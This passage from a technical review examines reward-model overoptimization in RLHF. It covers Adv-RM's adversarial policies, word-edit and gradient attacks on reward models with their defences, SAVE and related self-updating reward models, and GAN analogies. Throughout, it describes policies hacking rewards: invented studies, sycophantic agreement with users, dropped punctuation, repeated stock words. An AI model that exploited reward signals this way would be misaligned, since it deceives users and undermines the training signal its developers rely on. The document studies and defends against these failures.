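On 128 test prompts, the adversary succeeded every time by both the ordinary and the strict measure. On the training prompts, it succeeded 99% of the time by the ordinary measure and 93% by the strict one. A policy trained against *r₁* for three times as many steps as it took to reach its best quality succeeded only 8% of the time, because its answers were often good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, succeeded 19% of the time on the test prompts by the ordinary measure and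 never by the strict one.

The full method reached 93% strict success on the training prompts. This fell to 73% without the filter, to 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

The team then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. For two of them, *r₂* was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. For Nemotron itself, *r₂* was an in-house NVIDIA reward model. Four annotators judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which answer. Two language models judged 128 pairs each, and their preference counted only if it stayed the same when the answers were swapped. The table gives the adversary's success rates in percent.

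| Reward model attacked | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2, 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron, 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4, 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The human-judged success rates against the two Nemotron models have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The 100% success rate against the Skywork model is also a little uncertain, because with about 50 pairs, a true rate as low as 94% would still produce no failures one time in 20. The adversary's advantage is not in doubt, since TextFooler and the over-trained policy succeeded only 13% to 24% of the time under human judges.

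Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model accepted nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the largest model rewarded writing without punctuation. Attacks involving the Skywork model showed some weak transfer, but none transferred between the two Nemotron models.

The judges differed most on the 70-billion-parameter model, where people confirmed 83% of the attacks and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the adversarial answers may fool language-model judges too, causing them to underestimate the attack. But these judges can also overestimate an attack. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model as successful, while people counted 20% and Llama 405B 2%. This matters because, with real preference data, the evidence that the attacks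 faded after two rounds comes from DeepSeek-R1 alone.

### Policies trained against the retrained reward model

The team trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against the retrained reward model and compared them with four alternatives: ordinary RLHF, the average score of a reward model ensemble, that average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, and RRM, which adds answers borrowed from other prompts.

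In the synthetic setting, over three seeds, the gold score held steady under Adv-RM but declined under ordinary training, and the Adv-RM answers grew little in length. The peak gold score was only slightly higher than with ordinary training. With real preference data, language models and a strong reward model judged the answers to 128 prompts, and the Adv-RM policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary RLHF policy. The runs were short, and ordinary training reached its best quality after about 50 steps in the synthetic setting and 80 with real data.

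The Adv-RM evaluation is better evidence about overoptimization than those of most methods in earlier sections, because it tracks quality throughout training instead of reporting a single win rate. It still doesn't measure the reward model's agreement with gold labels on the policy's own answers.

RRM came closest. The team calls it quite a strong baseline, though less stable than Adv-RM, and says a developer could use both. RRM also needs much less compute because it doesn't train an adversary. Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours, and Adv-RM with two rounds took 672. Training each adversary takes 192 GPU-hours, the same as training a normal policy. The Adv-RM total equals the compute for three reward models, two adversaries and the final policy, so it seems to leave out training *r₂*.

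The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Most of this gain came from the hard chat category, which rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, while ordinary chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. The overall gain is no larger than the sampling error of either average. RewardBench is also not an independent test, because the team chose each reward model's checkpoint by its RewardBench score. The result shows little more than that adversarial training did no visible harm to ordinary accuracy.

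About 1,000 adversarial samples gave the best policies, and adding more made them worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to larger amounts because the samples are not very diverse. Wrong labels are a less likely cause because the test used the synthetic setting, where nearly all the adversarial answers were worse than the answers they were paired with.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever earns the most reward, so the adversarial policy has little incentive to vary its answers. Once it finds that dropping punctuation works, it can do that for every prompt, and a thousand pairs may then all correct the same mistake in the reward model. It is less clear why training on such pairs would also stop answers from growing longer. If the adversarial answers were longer than their SFT partners, rejecting them would also lower the reward for length,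 but the team didn't test this.

### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM can correct *r₁* only where *r₂* is right. We can see why by splitting each score into the true quality *q*, an error *c* that both reward models make, and an error *u* that only one makes.

$$r_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad r_2 = q + c + u_2$$

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = -(\lambda - 1)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

The first term shows that the adversary's reward rises as quality falls, as intended. Its reward also falls for any answer that both models overrate. Suppose, in the running example, that inventing a study raises both scores by 0.5. With *λ* = 10, each invented study lowers the adversary's reward by 4.5, so it learns not to invent studies, and the retraining data includes no pairs that teach the reward model to score them lower. An ordinary policy, trained on *r₁* alone, still gains 0.5 for each invented study.

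The last term causes the opposite mistake. The adversary gets ten points for every point by which *r₂* underrates an answer, so it can also find decent answers that *r₂* scores low, and the filter will accept them as bad. This was rare in the synthetic setting. In the attacks on the two Nemotron models, people did not find the adversarial answer worse in 17% and 21% of pairs, so the labels for those pairs would be wrong or at least doubtful.

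Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of the first problem. Suppose two reward models both give an answer a score of 1.5. The answer may deserve 1.5, or it may deserve 0.5, with both models overrating it by 1. Shifting any amount from quality to shared error in this way doesn't change the scores or any statistic computed from them. No amount of disagreement data can distinguish the two cases without outside information about quality or an assumption about the errors.

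They also show that disagreement is smallest when the danger is greatest. If two reward models' errors each have variance *σ²* and correlation *ρ*, then

$$\text{expected disagreement} = \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{2}, \qquad \text{variance of the average error} = \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

where disagreement means the average squared distance of the two scores from their mean. With independent errors, both quantities are 0.5*σ²*. With a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.05*σ²* while the variance of the average error rises to 0.95*σ²*. An adversary searching for disagreement finds almost nothing, and a policy trained on the average has nearly as much error to exploit as with one reward model.

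The overlap between real reward models' errors is harder to measure. In a small audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models gave about as much protection against error as 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks the same as an error that all four models share.

Exploits shared by a whole ensemble do occur in policy training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out human comparisons but gave different scores to answers from trained policies. Reward models with the same pretraining gave much more similar scores than those with different pretraining, including on answers that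 the others rated lower. The two reward models in Adv-RM's synthetic experiment differed only in the order of their training data, so they belong to the less diverse kind. The attacks on the public models used a different reward model as *r₂*, which should make shared exploits less likely.

Averaging reward models with different pretraining seeds improved policies. When reward models picked the best of several summaries, the picks beat the SFT model's summaries 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with an ensemble whose members had different ones. But some exploits remained even with the most diverse ensembles. On helpfulness prompts, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human preference data were lists. After policy training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were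 lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was based on human preferences, and lost their numbers when it was based on factual accuracy.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the policy moving far from the reward models' training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They disagree mainly about answers near the boundary between good and bad, so an adversary that looks for disagreement would miss these exploits. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and call for a better way to detect unfamiliar answers. Detectors that use a reward model's internal representations are one candidate.

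### Attacks that the reward model did not train on

An adversary may stop finding exploits because none are left within its reach or because it isn't searching hard enough. Adv-RM's results can't distinguish between these explanations, because the same procedure generated the training data and tested the result. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) points out that Adv-RM's reward models were never tested against standard attacks.

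Their study covers three kinds of model that score texts: reward models and two kinds used in search engines. Results for one of the search models, which ranks passages for a query, show that a weak test can make a model look more robust than it is. Training this model against simple edits cut the success rate of such edits from 72% to 9% when the attacker could make up to 128 edits, but only from 99.7% to 78% when the attacker could make up to 512 edits and search more widely.

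The team tried four attacks on reward models. The first makes simple edits, such as swapping letters or duplicating words. The second replaces word pieces using the reward model's gradients, so the attacker needs access to its parameters. The third swaps in words that are plausible in context according to a language model. In these three, the attacker edits a rejected answer for up to 512 steps and succeeds if the edited answer outscores the preferred one. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

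The defences need no human labels either. For each answer in the preference data, training creates a damaged version *ỹ* and penalizes the reward model if the damage raises the score:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

If an answer scores 1.0 and its damaged copy 1.4, the penalty is 0.16*w*. If the copy scores lower, there is no penalty. Another defence, projected gradient descent (PGD), leaves the text unchanged and slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word piece in the direction that increases the loss.

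The table shows each attack's success rate, in percent, against 3-billion-parameter reward models trained at medium strength. The last column shows ordinary accuracy, averaged over two benchmarks of human and expert preferences.

| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.3 | 63.3 |
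| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.8 | 63.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.0 | 63.2 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 63.3 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.2 | 62.7 |
| All but paraphrases | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 | 62.9 |

Each defence works best against its own attack and less well against the others. No defence used plausible word swaps in training, and that attack still succeeds at least 96% of the time. The defences did slow it down, and against the combined defence it needed 83 steps on average, up from 49. Some of these successes may not be errors, because a plausible swap can improve an answer. In one published example, the edits turned the last part of a harmful answer partly into a disclaimer.

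Paraphrase training, which teaches the reward model to give similar scores to rewordings of the same answer, helped very little. *reWordBench* (2025) had reported that this training also protects against other kinds of change and roughly halves the loss of accuracy on hard chat prompts. The two results may be compatible, since an attacker who tries hundreds of edits and keeps the best is a much harder test than a fixed set of changes.

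More preference data doesn't solve the problem either. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models were trained on 26 million preference pairs, but simple edits still fooled the 3-billion-parameter version 57% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter version 84% of the time.

The team then trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against an ordinary reward model and against reward models hardened with the combined defence at medium and high strength. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers on 1,774 prompts. With the larger of two KL penalties, it preferred the policy trained against the medium-strength model in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy trained against the ordinary model in 39.9%, and the rest were ties. With the smaller penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. Both differences are statistically significant, though small.

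Policies trained against the hardened models also moved less far from their starting point, which Tamber and colleagues see as a sign of less reward exploitation. Weaker training could also explain the smaller movement, but not why the judge preferred the results. They didn't train the policies until quality collapsed, however, so they can't say how much longer the hardened models would have lasted, which is Adv-RM's main result.

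The combined defence had a small and inconsistent effect on ordinary accuracy. It lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model but raised it from 66.9% to 67.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model at medium strength. At high strength, the larger model scored 67.1%, almost the same as with no defence, yet policies trained against it still beat those trained against the ordinary reward model. Cooper showed the same pattern.

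A broader test set might reveal more of these differences. *HARVE* (2026) introduces one with 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward exploitation, and eight reward models failed badly on some of them. Such a set can show whether training against one adversary has left other known exploits in place, but it remains a fixed list. Tamber and colleagues' attacks also all start from answers in the preference data, while during RLHF a reward model has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing.

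## Using the policy in training as the reward model's adversary

Adv-RM trains a second policy just to attack the reward model. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Flip Side of RLHF* that developers don't need one, because ordinary training already moves the policy toward answers the reward model scores incorrectly. Their method, Self-supervised reward model improvement via Value-Anchored On-policy Feedback (SAVE), updates the reward model on the policy's own samples at every training step, without human labels or an outside judge.

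SAVE raised a small reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and most policies trained with it did slightly better. Other experiments support the claim that policy training produces hard examples. But SAVE labels those examples with the reward model's own scores, so it treats an answer with an undeserved high score as a good one.

### A training target from the average score

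SAVE gives the reward model a second output, the value head, which reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the current policy's answers to it. This prediction, *V(x)*, is the anchor. The advantage of a policy sample is its score minus the anchor:

$$a(x,y) = r(x,y) - V(x)$$

A sample with a positive advantage becomes a good example, and one with a negative advantage becomes a bad example. Before reinforcement learning starts, the team fits the value head on 16 answers to each prompt while the rest of the reward model stays frozen. Each training step then runs as follows:

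1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model computes their advantages.
2. SAVE drops answers too close to the anchor. At the start, an advantage must be at least 1.10 in either direction. The cutoff falls to 0.51 a quarter of the way through the run and to zero at the halfway point, after which every answer stays in.
3. SAVE drops any prompt whose remaining answers all lie on one side of the anchor.
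4. The reward model trains on the remaining answers, and the value head trains toward the new average score.
5. The updated reward model scores and filters the same answers again, and the policy trains on the result.

Step 4 uses two losses. With *Y⁺* for the good examples and *Y⁻* for the bad ones, the ranking loss is

$$\ell_{\text{rank}} = -\frac{1}{|Y^+|}\sum_{y \in Y^+} \log \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)} + \sum_{y' \in Y^+} e^{r(x,y')}} \;-\; \log \frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)} + \sum_{y \in Y^-} e^{r(x,y)}}$$

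Its first term pushes the good examples above the anchor, and its second term pushes the bad ones below it. The calibration loss is the squared difference between the anchor and the average score of all 16 answers:

$$\ell_{\text{cal}} = \Big(V(x) - \tfrac{1}{16}\textstyle\sum_j r(x,y_j)\Big)^2$$

Neither loss includes the true reward, and calibration here means only that the anchor matches the reward model's own average. This differs from the calibration of confidence that He and colleagues measured for SSRM.

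### One update with invented numbers

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about vitamin C and colds, and the anchor is 1.4. All the numbers are invented. The last two columns show how far one unit of gradient descent on the ranking loss would move each score directly.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Change early in training | Change in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented study | 3.0 | +1.6 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
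| Honest, well explained | 2.6 | +1.2 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Honest, one sentence | 1.2 | −0.2 | none | −0.42 |
| Off topic | −0.8 | −2.2 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The ranking loss raises the good examples' scores as a group but also brings them closer together, so the gap between the invented study and the well-explained honest answer shrinks from 0.40 to 0.22. Ordinary self-training wouldn't make this small correction, since it would treat the higher-scoring answer as the winner. After the early update, the four scores still average about 1.5, and the value head moves from 1.4 toward that average.

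The short honest answer does worse. Early in training, the filter removes it because it is so close to the anchor. In the second half, it becomes a bad example, and the loss lowers its score the most because the loss acts most strongly on the highest-scoring bad examples. The gap between its score and that of the answer citing the invented study grows from 1.8 to 2.2. The update uses no information about whether the study is invented.

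### The minimax objective

Let *φ* stand for the reward model's parameters, including the value head, and *θ* for the policy's. *L(φ, θ)* is the average of the two losses on samples from the policy. The joint objective subtracts a KL penalty:

$$M(\phi, \theta) = L(\phi, \theta) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \min_{\phi} \max_{\theta} M(\phi, \theta)$$

The policy learns to produce answers that maximize the reward model's loss while staying near the reference model, and the reward model learns to minimize that maximum loss.

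SAVE's policy doesn't train on this objective. It trains on the ordinary one, *J*, which rewards high scores. Wang and colleagues connect the two with a lemma stating that during overoptimization the ordinary policy gradient also points uphill on *M*:

$$\langle \nabla_\theta J,\; \nabla_\theta M \rangle > 0$$

The lemma splits each score into the true reward and an error *ε*, and defines *S* as the average of *ε²* over the policy's samples. It then assumes that a small step along the ordinary policy gradient has three effects:

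- *S* rises, so the policy moves toward answers that the reward model misjudges.
- *L* rises by at least *c* times the rise in *S*, for some positive constant *c*.
- The KL penalty rises by less than *c* times the rise in *S*.

The proof then takes one line. If *ΔS*, *ΔL* and *ΔK* are the changes in *S*, *L* and the KL divergence, then

$$\Delta M = \Delta L - \beta\,\Delta K \;\ge\; c\,\Delta S - \beta\,\Delta K \;>\; 0$$

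The lemma's assumptions nearly restate its conclusion. Whenever *S* and *L* both rise, setting *c* = *ΔL/ΔS* satisfies the second assumption and turns the third into *ΔL* > *β ΔK*, which is the condition for *M* to rise. The lemma therefore describes when ordinary training acts as an adversary, but gives no reason to expect that it will.

### Does policy training find the reward model's errors?

The first assumption has some independent support. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied a language model answering trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong on 3.1% of questions at first and on 37.7% after optimization against the judge. The team computed the effect of optimization exactly instead of training a policy.

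Correcting the judge with 256 true labels on the original model's answers left its error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on answers drawn from near the optimized model reduced it to 2.1%. Optimization led the model to the judge's mistakes, but the true labels corrected them. SAVE would have labelled an answer that agrees with the user as a good example, because the judge itself gave it a high score.

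The assumption can fail before overoptimization begins, a period the lemma doesn't cover. The policy's true quality usually improves first and declines later, as Gao and colleagues found and *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also describes. Squared error may already be growing while quality improves, for example if the score rises by 1.0 and the true reward by only 0.7. But it can also fall. Suppose the reward model overrates garbled answers by one point, still ranks them last, and scores everything else correctly. If training cuts garbled answers from 20% of samples to 5%, *S* falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and the policy's samples become easier for the reward model.

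The second assumption is weaker still, because it ties an error that nobody can observe to a loss computed without the true reward. *L* can rise even if the reward model is perfect. Suppose every good example scores 3.0 and the anchor stays at 1.4. The first term of the ranking loss is 0.79 with two good examples in a group and 2.10 with eight, so it rises just because the policy writes good answers more often.

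*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets up a similar game for RLHF, in which the adversary is the policy trained against the current reward model. It treats the reward error as unknown and uses human feedback on the policy's answers instead.

### Results on reward-model benchmarks

Wang and colleagues started from the 3-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the models that Tamber and colleagues attacked. The policies were Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 billion, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Each run lasted 320 steps, or about 164,000 answers. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks of preference pairs, including RewardBench.

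| Reward model | With Qwen 2.5 3B | With Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on fixed preference pairs | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Pairs of highest- and lowest-scoring answers | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group average used directly as the anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE without the changing filter | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

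The team cites the frozen-policy row as support for the lemma, since SAVE did better when the policy kept training. The difference is 0.3 points with Qwen 2.5 and 0.8 with Qwen 3. About two thirds of the larger gap comes from JudgeBench, where SAVE got 71.4% and the frozen-policy version 68.3%, a difference of 11 of the 350 pairs. Replacing GRPO with RLOO or GSPO, two related algorithms, gave averages between 76.4 and 76.8.

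Wang and colleagues also varied the learning rates, the number of answers per prompt and the filter's starting cutoff, using Qwen 2.5. The averages ranged from 76.4 to 76.7, and the main settings were best or tied for best in every sweep. Since the sweeps used the same six benchmarks as the main comparison, choosing settings by their scores on those benchmarks may account for part of SAVE's lead over more training on fixed pairs, which averaged 76.4.

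All these figures measure benchmark accuracy on answers that other models wrote. The experiments had no gold reward, and the team didn't measure the reward model's agreement with any outside judge on the policy's own samples, or the calibration of its confidence, before or after training. So the results can't show whether SAVE corrected the errors that the policy exposed.

### Results for the policies

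GPT-4.1 mini judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2, against reference answers from GPT-5.2, and on Arena-Hard. The table gives win rates.

| Policy | Qwen 2.5, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Qwen 2.5, AlpacaEval, raw | Qwen 3, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Qwen 3, AlpacaEval, raw | Qwen 3, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.4 | 18.4 | 50.0 | 58.6 | 31.9 |
| GRPO, frozen reward model | 16.3 | 24.4 | 51.7 | 59.8 | 30.2 |
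| Trained alongside SAVE | 17.9 | 21.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 | 33.5 |
| New policy, finished SAVE reward model | 20.2 | 27.7 | 54.2 | 62.4 | 33.9 |

Most gains over GRPO are about the size of the sampling error. For Qwen 3, a difference between two AlpacaEval win rates has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The clearest gain, 3.9 points for the new Qwen 2.5 policy, is about two standard errors. Wang and colleagues write that both SAVE variants consistently beat plain GRPO, but the Qwen 2.5 policy trained alongside SAVE had a lower raw win rate than GRPO's.

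The new policies did better than those trained alongside the changing reward model on all but one measure, so the improvement carried over to new policies, and the reward model didn't have to keep changing to help. SAVE also drops answers near the anchor from the policy's own update, and this filtering may explain some of the gain from training the two models together.

Only the Arena-Hard results offer possible evidence of overoptimization. Plain GRPO left Qwen 3 at 30.2%, below its starting 31.9%, while SAVE ended above it. SAVE may have prevented overoptimization, but the drop under GRPO is small, and the same GRPO policy improved on AlpacaEval. Confirming it would take a curve of judged quality against the reward model's score during training, which the paper doesn't include. SAVE added only three hours to a 26-hour GRPO run, whereas Adv-RM used three times as much compute as ordinary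 RLHF.

### When the anchor is wrong

A misplaced anchor changes the labels. If the anchor in the vitamin C example were 2.8, the well-explained honest answer, which scored 2.6, would be labeled a bad example once the filter had relaxed. If the anchor were 3.5, all four answers would score below it, and SAVE would drop the prompt.

One case in Wang and colleagues' paper shows a large error in the anchor, though they present it as a success. The prompt asks for the topic of a passage about early colour film. The policy's answers include two correct ones, "Color cinematography", which scores 7.469, and "Color motion-picture photography", which scores 7.719. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers would teach the reward model to prefer one over the other. SAVE puts both above its anchor of 5.375, so it doesn't train the reward model to prefer either one over the other.

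If these are the highest and lowest scores in the group, as the comparison implies, the group's average lies between them, so the anchor is at least 2.1 points below the average it was trained to predict. An accurate anchor would have fallen between the two scores. Because no answer in the group scores below 5.375, SAVE would drop this prompt from training.

The results for the group average support the same conclusion. Using that average as the anchor cut accuracy by about seven points, even though it is the value head's training target. Wang and colleagues conclude that SAVE needs a learned anchor. This may be because a group's average always has scores on both sides of it, even when all 16 answers are equally good, whereas an inaccurate anchor can fall outside the group's range of scores, which removes the prompt. Counting the prompts that SAVE drops would test this.

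Even an accurate anchor carries over the reward model's errors. If an exploit adds 0.5 to every answer's score, the anchor also rises by 0.5 and the advantages don't change. Exploits can become this common. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained on creative writing with a fixed reward model ended up using the word "galactic" in almost all its stories. With sixteen such stories, SAVE has no comparison that could lower the score for using the word.

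### Two other updates during policy training

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia et al., 2026) describes R2M, which also updates the reward model at every step. The reward model takes the policy's hidden states (the numbers the policy's last layer computes for each word) as an extra input. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and uses these pairs to train only the scoring layer and the module that reads the hidden states. An extra loss term spreads the scores apart, much as MetaRM does.

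The reward model's accuracy on fixed UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. On Reddit summaries, GRPO with a frozen reward model had a win rate of 75.2%. The same kind of self-labelled update without the hidden states lowered this to 67.0%, while the full method raised it to 81.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of the simpler version to labels that come from the reward model itself. With a Qwen 2.5 3B policy and GRPO, R2M added 3.1 points to the length-controlled win rate in Huang and colleagues' experiments but only 1.1 in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

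Baldo and colleagues keep a fixed reward model as the main measure of quality and subtract penalties from its score. In Dynalize, their method, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's answers every five steps and describes a habit that the reward model seems to overrate. A smaller model then checks every answer for the listed habits, and each one found lowers the answer's score by 0.5 points. In clinical counselling, a policy trained on the reward model alone reached 3.69 on an outside benchmark and then fell to 3.39, while one trained with Dynalize ended at 3.84. The team also retrained the reward model on the habits Dynalize had found, but this did not prevent further reward hacking.

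### Stability over many rounds

SAVE trains for only 320 steps, too few to show whether the alternation stays stable. Unlike MetaRM, DIAL and SSRM, it doesn't use the original human pairs to update the reward model during the run. The reward model stays near its starting point mainly because of a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which the team chose partly to avoid amplifying noisy labels.

Alternating updates can work well for several rounds. In *CAFE* (2026), a search agent and the model that gives it feedback took turns training for five rounds and reached 86.6 on a question-answering test, compared with 83.6 when only the agent trained. From the third round on, each agent did best with the feedback model from its own round.

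Longer runs look less favourable. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alternated on a fixed schedule between training a policy and training a model that writes the scoring criteria, for 1,000 steps in total. The policy learns nothing from a prompt when every answer gets the same reward. The share of such prompts stayed between 27% and 32% through step 800, then rose to 44%. Average benchmark performance was 60.8 at step 500 and 61.0 at step 1,000.

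Fresh human feedback in every round doesn't guarantee that a policy will recover from overoptimization either. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but that policies often failed to recover from early overoptimization if they didn't restart from the base model. SAVE's policy never restarts during training, and the new policies that Wang and colleagues trained afterwards did better.

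Two models that adapt to each other can also settle on the same errors and exploits unless outside preferences or strong adversarial competition keep this in check, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an extreme case in which a policy with 1.5 billion parameters trained on its own most common answers to competition mathematics problems. Nearly all those answers were wrong. Eventually almost every attempt at a problem gave the same answer, and the policy's accuracy fell to zero.

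## What the adversarial game shares with GANs and imitation learning

Adv-RM and SAVE both set a reward model against a policy that exposes the reward model's mistakes. Researchers had already used such games to generate images and to teach simulated robots from examples, and the same mathematics applies to reward models. If every preferred answer comes from one model and every rejected answer from another, the reward model learns to tell the two models apart. A policy trained against it then moves toward the first model, whether or not that model's answers are better. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) limited this problem by keeping human comparisons in the loss. Without them, its reward model agreed with people on 56.6% of pairs, compared with 63.0% for one trained on human comparisons alone.

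### A discriminator's output as the reward

A generative adversarial network (GAN), as Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator *D* estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. With *p* for the distribution of the real data and *q* for that of the generator's samples, the two networks pull one objective in opposite directions:

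$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log\left(1 - D(x)\right)\right]$$

For each sample, the best discriminator maximizes *p*(*x*) log *D* + *q*(*x*) log(1 − *D*), which gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

The optimal discriminator gives 0.75 to an image three times as likely under the real data distribution *p* as under the generator's distribution *q*. Against this discriminator, the objective equals twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between *p* and *q*, minus log 4. This divergence is a symmetric measure based on the KL divergence, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best generator therefore reproduces the real data distribution, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every sample.

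Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), replaced the generator with a policy and the real data with recordings of an expert. Each data point is a situation *s* and the action *a* taken in it. In their convention, *D* is the probability that the pair came from the learner, *π*, instead of the expert, *π*<sub>E</sub>:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

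*H* is the policy's entropy, which is higher when its actions are more varied. The policy receives −log *D*(*s*, *a*) as its reward and never sees the task's own score. On a simulated humanoid, policies that copied the expert's actions by supervised learning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size.

This reward measures only resemblance to the expert. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that GAIL doesn't recover the reward function behind the expert's behaviour. If the demonstrations are flawed, the policy will be flawed too, according to *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019).

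### What the preference loss learns from two sources

Some GANs train on pairs, as reward models do. In *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), the discriminator compares one real sample with one generated sample, and its loss is −log *σ*(*C*(real) − *C*(generated)), where *C* is the raw score. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the real sample as the preferred answer.

Suppose that the preferred answer to a prompt always comes from *p* and the rejected one from *q*. Take any two answers *a* and *b*, with a score gap of *Δ* = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*). A pair in which *a* beats *b* has probability *p*(*a*)*q*(*b*), and the reverse has probability *p*(*b*)*q*(*a*). These pairs contribute

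$$-p(a)\,q(b)\log\sigma(\Delta) - p(b)\,q(a)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

to the expected loss. The minimum lies where *σ*(*Δ*) equals the share of these pairs that *a* wins, which means

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p(a)\,q(b)}{p(b)\,q(a)} = \log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{q(b)}$$

The scores *r*(*y*) = log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*)) + *c* meet this condition for every pair at once, so they minimize the whole loss. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a reward model that can give each answer any score. This is the GAN result in another form, since log(*D*\*/(1 − *D*\*)) = log(*p*/*q*).

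Now let *p* be the SFT model and *q* the current policy. The table sorts their answers to the question about vitamin C and colds into three types. The percentages are invented.

| Answer | SFT model | Current policy | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, one sentence | 70% | 10% | 7 | 1.95 |
| Honest, well explained | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| Cites an invented study | 10% | 30% | 1/3 | −1.10 |

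The reward model lowers the score of the answer with the invented study, as the developer wanted. It also lowers the score of the well-explained honest answer by the same amount, because reinforcement learning made both types of answer three times as common.

Suppose the policy then trains on these scores with β = 1 and a KL penalty measured from the current policy. Multiplying each percentage in the third column by its ratio gives the optimal policy's percentages, which are 70%, 20% and 10%. These match the SFT model, so training has undone both the exploit's growth and the improvement. If the developer draws new samples and retrains the reward model, *p* equals *q* and every answer gets the same score. The reward model then contains no information about preferences, just as a GAN's discriminator ends up outputting 1/2 for every sample.

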